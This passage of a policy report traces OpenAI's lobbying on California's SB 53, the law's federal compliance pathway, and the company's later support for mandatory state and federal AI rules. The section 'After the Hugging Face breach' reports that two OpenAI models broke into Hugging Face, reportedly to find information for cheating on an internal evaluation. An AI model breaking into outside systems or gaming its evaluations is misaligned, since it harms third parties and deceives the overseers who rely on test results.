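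The critics didn't engage with this argument in much depth. Mowshowitz dismissed it as jingoism. nomadsvagabonds replied that California's rules on emissions and privacy had often shaped national and global standards, and that strong transparency rules would reinforce democratic accountability. Both claims may be true, but they don't address whether the rules would slow American developers.

The trade associations had a better security argument, which Lehane did not use. In July they compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its guards' protocols and a blueprint of its security cameras online. In September they added that hackers or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries of internal risks that developers would send to the state.

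That second danger is real, because a collection of reports on unreleased models would be an attractive target. By then the bill required less detail in published frameworks and allowed redactions for cybersecurity and national security. It also required the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the internal-use reports to staff who needed to see them. Those measures address much of the objection to publication, but the safety of the confidential reports depends on how well the office protects them.

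### OpenAI's nonprofit mission

Near the end of the letter, Lehane described OpenAI as "a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, benefits all of humanity.

Mowshowitz thought the difference was very important, because the best way to ensure that AGI benefits humanity might be not to build it. Brundage complained that OpenAI's policy team kept finding "new and creative ways to misstate OpenAI's mission". He thought the company should be more careful while courts were hearing cases about whether it had strayed from its purpose.

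The critics were right about the wording, but the wording is weak evidence of a deliberate change. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the company's founding goal as "creating safe artificial general intelligence" for humanity's benefit. Even the attorneys general of California and Delaware, in a September 2025 letter criticizing OpenAI's safety record, said the company had committed itself "to build safe AGI to benefit all humanity". Lehane's version is looser than either, since it drops "safe" and replaces AGI with AI in general.

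"Non-profit" was also an incomplete description. As nomadsvagabonds explained, a nonprofit board oversaw a for-profit subsidiary that developed and sold the models, and OpenAI was trying to restructure that subsidiary. Legal form is also a poor guide to whether an organisation needs oversight; states inspect nonprofit hospitals, for example.

### Federal leadership and OpenAI's motives

Mowshowitz shared Brundage's complaint that OpenAI invoked federal leadership without proposing a federal law. He added that the only federal proposal to gain much support would have blocked state action and replaced it with nothing.

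Brundage's claim that OpenAI had "literally never" set out coherent principles for federal legislation is a little too strong. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. But in March 2025 the company instead proposed to the White House voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws, and its letter to Newsom did not outline any binding federal duties. The critics' charge fairly describes OpenAI's position when Lehane wrote the letter.

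OpenAI could have preferred federal rules without seeking a waiver from California's. Anthropic also preferred federal regulation to a patchwork of state rules, but endorsed SB 53 because AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In September, Wiener said he too would prefer federal regulation, "but I'm not holding my breath for that", according to NBC News Clone's *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures*.

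Critics' claims about OpenAI's motives are harder to test. Brundage suspected that the real strategy was to "make number of bills go down". He pointed out that Lehane could easily have discussed how SB 53 was stronger than the EU code on public transparency, but did not. Mowshowitz connected the letter to Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million to oppose state AI regulation. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed the fund, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that Lehane helped conceive it. These facts suggest that senior people at OpenAI wanted fewer state rules, which the letter itself makes fairly clear, but they don't prove that Lehane was insincere about harmonization.

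PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) offered a more ordinary explanation. It reported that OpenAI began to see the states as a quicker route to consistent rules after an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws collapsed. The company had already accepted the burden of following the EU code and wanted other jurisdictions to use it as a model. That is a reasonable commercial motive, and it fits the letter's emphasis on Europe. But PYMNTS made the proposal sound milder than it was by saying that signatories would be "presumptively compliant". A presumption would normally let California present evidence that a company had fallen short, and Lehane's wording did not provide for that.

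OpenAI defended itself in October, during a dispute with Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. Kwon wrote, "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*). Mowshowitz replied that the letter plainly was opposition. Kwon was correct that Lehane had not asked Newsom to veto the bill, but "comments for harmonization" is a very mild description of a request to excuse OpenAI from the bill's requirements.

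Some of what the critics took for bad faith could also be carelessness. Brundage himself wrote that the letter was "clearly not written by people who know what they're talking about". Possible signs of carelessness include the doubtful date, the confusion over "national frameworks", and the phrase "transition technology" in the Space Race passage, which became "transistor innovation" in OpenAI's post the next day. But carelessness would not explain the central request, which Lehane put in bold type and OpenAI repeated in the post.

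## What did California enact, and what has OpenAI argued since?

California did not adopt Lehane's waiver, but SB 53 allows a narrow form of deemed compliance. A developer may meet the law's incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state has already approved as equivalent. OpenAI welcomed the law when Newsom signed it. Four weeks later, it asked the White House to help override such laws for companies that worked with CAISI. By September 2026, it supported mandatory state and federal rules.

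### The federal pathway

The California Legislature put the pathway in section 22757.13, which covers critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may, but need not, adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The designated document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.

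Once a designation exists, a developer can use it by declaring its intent to the office. The developer then counts as complying with section 22757.13, but only to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short, it violates California law. This treatment lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which the office must do if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

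| | Lehane's request | SB 53's federal pathway |
|---|---|---|
| What can replace state requirements | The EU code, a parallel framework or a federal agreement | A federal law, regulation or guidance document |
| Check for equivalence | None proposed | By the Office of Emergency Services, in advance |
| What the developer does | Signs the framework or enters the agreement | Declares its intent, then meets the standard |
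| State duties replaced | All | Incident reporting only |
| If the developer breaks the substitute's terms | No consequence proposed | It violates California law |
| If the substitute becomes weaker | No consequence proposed | The office must revoke the designation |

OpenAI's agreement with CAISI could not qualify, because an agreement is not a law, regulation or guidance document. CAISI could publish guidance that did qualify, if its reporting standards were strict enough. That guidance could be voluntary under federal law, since California would enforce it against any developer that had declared its intent to follow it. Lehane, by contrast, had proposed that a voluntary federal agreement release a company from binding state rules.

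The EU code cannot qualify either, however strict it is. That is a little odd, because the code's reporting deadlines are shorter than California's for most incidents. The law does give international standards a role in updating its definitions. Each year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must consider the thresholds in those standards when it recommends whether to change the definitions that decide which developers and models SB 53 covers. It must align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow.

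A significant weakness of the pathway is that a federal standard can qualify without requiring any report to California. The state might then not learn of an incident unless federal officials passed on the news, and it would struggle to tell whether a developer had followed the standard. The office must begin sending the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and that summary could omit incidents reported only to federal officials.

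By early December 2026 there was no sign that the office had designated a federal standard, and there may have been nothing suitable to designate. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026), Newsom condemned the federal government's "reckless failure to create any form of meaningful AI oversight". Such wording is unsurprising from a political opponent of the Trump administration, but Newsom is unlikely to have written this if California had just approved a federal equivalent.

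### Contracts, federal law and local rules

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body, or where federal law overrides it. The federal law clause changes little, since valid federal law already overrides state law under the US Constitution. The contract clause is a real concession, because a private company normally cannot escape a state law by signing a contract that conflicts with it. The word "strictly" suggests that the company would have to show it could not obey both the contract and SB 53.

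The act also overrides any rule that a city, county or other local body has adopted since the start of 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. OpenAI wanted Congress to override state rules in a similar way.

### When the pathway entered the bill

The federal pathway was in the bill by 5 September 2025, according to the second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It is unlikely to be much older in its present form, because the August text sent incident reports to the Attorney General rather than the Office of Emergency Services. It therefore probably came after Lehane's letter, but that doesn't show that the letter caused it. The committee listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns. The list includes the override of local rules but not the federal pathway. The list was not exhaustive,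 though, and the committee did not say who proposed the pathway.

### Newsom's answer

Newsom accepted Lehane's aim but set a condition that Lehane had left out. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) agreed that oversight of AI safety, especially on national security, "involves joint work with the federal government", and that businesses should not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements across jurisdictions". But he was writing about what should happen if the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill". He encouraged legislators to align California's law with any such standards while keeping "the high bar established by SB 53".

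A testing agreement would not meet that condition, since it sets no national standard. Newsom did not mention the EU code. He described the incident-reporting pathway as fulfilling the state's obligation to avoid duplication, which suggests he thought it was enough until the federal government acted.

Newsom shared Lehane's hope that California could set an example for others, and called the state's position a chance to "provide a blueprint". But Lehane had wanted California to set that example by accepting federal and European frameworks, whereas Newsom was offering the state's own law.

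An OpenAI spokesperson said the law would be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if California implemented it correctly, according to SiliconANGLE's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025).

### The dispute over credit

Lehane soon claimed some of the credit, writing on LinkedIn that "we worked to improve SB 53" and that the law as passed offered "a clearer path" to bringing state and federal standards into line. In the same passage, which the newsletter thezvi reproduces, he said that OpenAI still preferred a single federal approach, possibly through CAISI, to a patchwork of state laws.

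Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the bill's co-sponsor Encode, wrote that he "literally laughed out loud" at the claim. He described the August letter as an attempt to gut the bill by waiving its requirements for any company that worked on evaluations with the federal government. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) reported Calvin's argument that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key safety and transparency requirements.

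Calvin was right about the exemption and, if anything, understated it, since signing the EU code would also have been enough to qualify. Lehane was right that the final version had a clearer path to federal harmonization, but he didn't show that OpenAI had helped put it there. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" and mentioned no company. OpenAI may have suggested narrower changes in private, but its main published proposal was the waiver.

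The dispute was bitter partly because OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin and Encode in August, during its litigation with Elon Musk, and demanded all their documents and communications about SB 53. Calvin called this intimidation, and the founder of the Midas Project, another critic of OpenAI, complained of a similarly broad subpoena about the company's restructuring. Kwon replied that subpoenas were routine, that asking for "all" documents was standard, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that had sided with Musk.

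### Back to the White House

On 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025) sent proposals to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Most concerned energy, manufacturing and jobs, but the national security section revived the bargain he had offered in March. He asked the administration to work with Congress on "liability protections" for companies that partnered with CAISI, such as overriding state laws on "frontier model security and safety". SB 53 is such a law, so OpenAI was asking Congress for much of what California had declined to grant.

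Two and a half months after recommending the EU code to Newsom, Lehane no longer offered Europe as a model and encouraged CAISI to "guard against burdensome international regulations". He did not name the code, and a company can support one foreign framework while fearing others.

Lehane proposed a milder form of deemed compliance elsewhere in the submission. He suggested that regulators treat companies that followed a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI, as "already meeting core compliance standards". He called this a "presumption of adequacy". He also wanted any future federal regulation to include safe harbors for companies that complied with recognized standards, and accredited assessments of whether they did. Those ideas are more defensible than the August request because they depend on what a company does after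 it signs.

### "Reverse federalism"

By the following summer, Lehane was describing state laws as a way to get a national standard, an approach he called "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published on 15 July. States would pass laws that "mirror one another" and together amount to a national standard in practice. Congress would then find it easier to write a federal law, because large states would already have agreed on its main contents.

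Lehane named three core elements: a documented safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He wrote that California had supplied the first, New York had shown that other states could adopt it, and Illinois had added independent verification. Lehane was now calling audits essential. The version of SB 53 pending when he wrote to Newsom had included annual audits, but legislators removed them before passing the bill.

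Lehane had moved from substitution to harmonization as his answer to the patchwork problem. Under reverse federalism, each state keeps its own rules and its power to enforce them, and companies save money because the rules are alike. He acknowledged that this works only if legislators resist adding to the common text, and warned that "policy creep" would bring the patchwork back.

He also wrote that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out "highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts". He wanted Congress to strengthen CAISI and have the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced models. Unlike in October, he didn't propose cooperation with CAISI as a way to avoid other duties. He wanted companies to face both federal testing and "clear requirements" on audits, incidents, security and whistleblowers.

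### After the Hugging Face breach

That same month, two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company's global affairs team published a LinkedIn post on 21 August 2026 asking California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that they would notice if a model hacked into a computer system or accessed confidential data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

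The requests were substantial because SB 53 doesn't prescribe how closely developers must monitor a model in training and might not require them to report a break-in like this one. The rules OpenAI requested would have applied to its own recent failure.

Stricter rules could also protect OpenAI from competition. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposals would push costs onto "independent model developers, smaller upstarts" and create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had taken substantial engineering work and computing power and had delayed its research. A newer company might find such demands harder to meet, as OpenAI had argued on behalf of startups a year earlier.

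How much the rules protected incumbents would depend on whom they covered. If California applied them only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, as it does with SB 53's main duties, few startups would pay anything. But a challenger just above that threshold would have much less revenue than OpenAI to cover the cost. Kimura himself thought the rules might both favour incumbents and be necessary, and the two are compatible.

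### Mandatory federal rules and four state bills

On 9 September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Until Congress acted, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He added that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", a less strict position than his warning about policy creep eight weeks earlier.

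Lehane also proposed requiring a developer to notify another organization promptly in writing if the developer's model, while under development or evaluation, got past that organization's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. This requirement would have applied directly to the Hugging Face case.

In the same post OpenAI endorsed four California bills, all of which became law that month.

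| Bill | What it does | Signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating independent organizations that verify AI safety | 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from covered audits | 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Limits minors' chatbot sessions and requires alerts to parents about threats of self-harm | 10 September |
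| AB 1864 | Makes gene-synthesis companies screen customers and orders | 30 September |

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported the first two signings, and Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported the third. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) states that Newsom approved the gene-synthesis bill.

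OpenAI endorsed the four bills after they had passed the legislature, though it had signalled its support for SB 1119 somewhat earlier. Newsom signed two of the bills on the day of Lehane's post, so OpenAI's support could have made little difference to those two. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills in the past and had reconsidered because of the "recent jump in capabilities".

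The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two auditing bills. It said they would create a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing, which might add to fragmentation. Lehane had made much the same argument to Newsom in 2025, but OpenAI now supported the bills.

He was less candid about SB 53, which he listed among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI did support the law by August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen it. But his claim is misleading about 2025, when Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill*.

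### What changed and what stayed the same

OpenAI's biggest change was to accept binding state and federal duties. In 2026 Lehane supported state disclosure laws and independent audits, and wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory. In his two 2026 posts, he did not ask for an exemption for companies that sign the EU code or work with CAISI.

Lehane's view of who should examine the models changed much less. Even while endorsing SB 813, he wrote that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments, because it could set consistent standards for assessors and control their access to sensitive information. He supported California's version "in the absence of federal action".

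Lehane also did not say whether a federal law should override state laws or set a minimum that states could exceed. He wrote in July that federal and state efforts should "reinforce one another", but he also wanted a "single national frontier safety regime", and the two posts are consistent with either outcome. If a federal law overrode state laws, OpenAI would get the uniformity it wanted in 2025, but with mandatory federal duties instead of voluntary ones.

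On 18 November, Newsom's office proposed that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Under the proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful successors. These recommendations would need new legislation to take full effect. They may soon test how far OpenAI's support for state rules extends, because California would oversee the kind of technical assessment that Lehane has wanted to leave mainly to the federal government.
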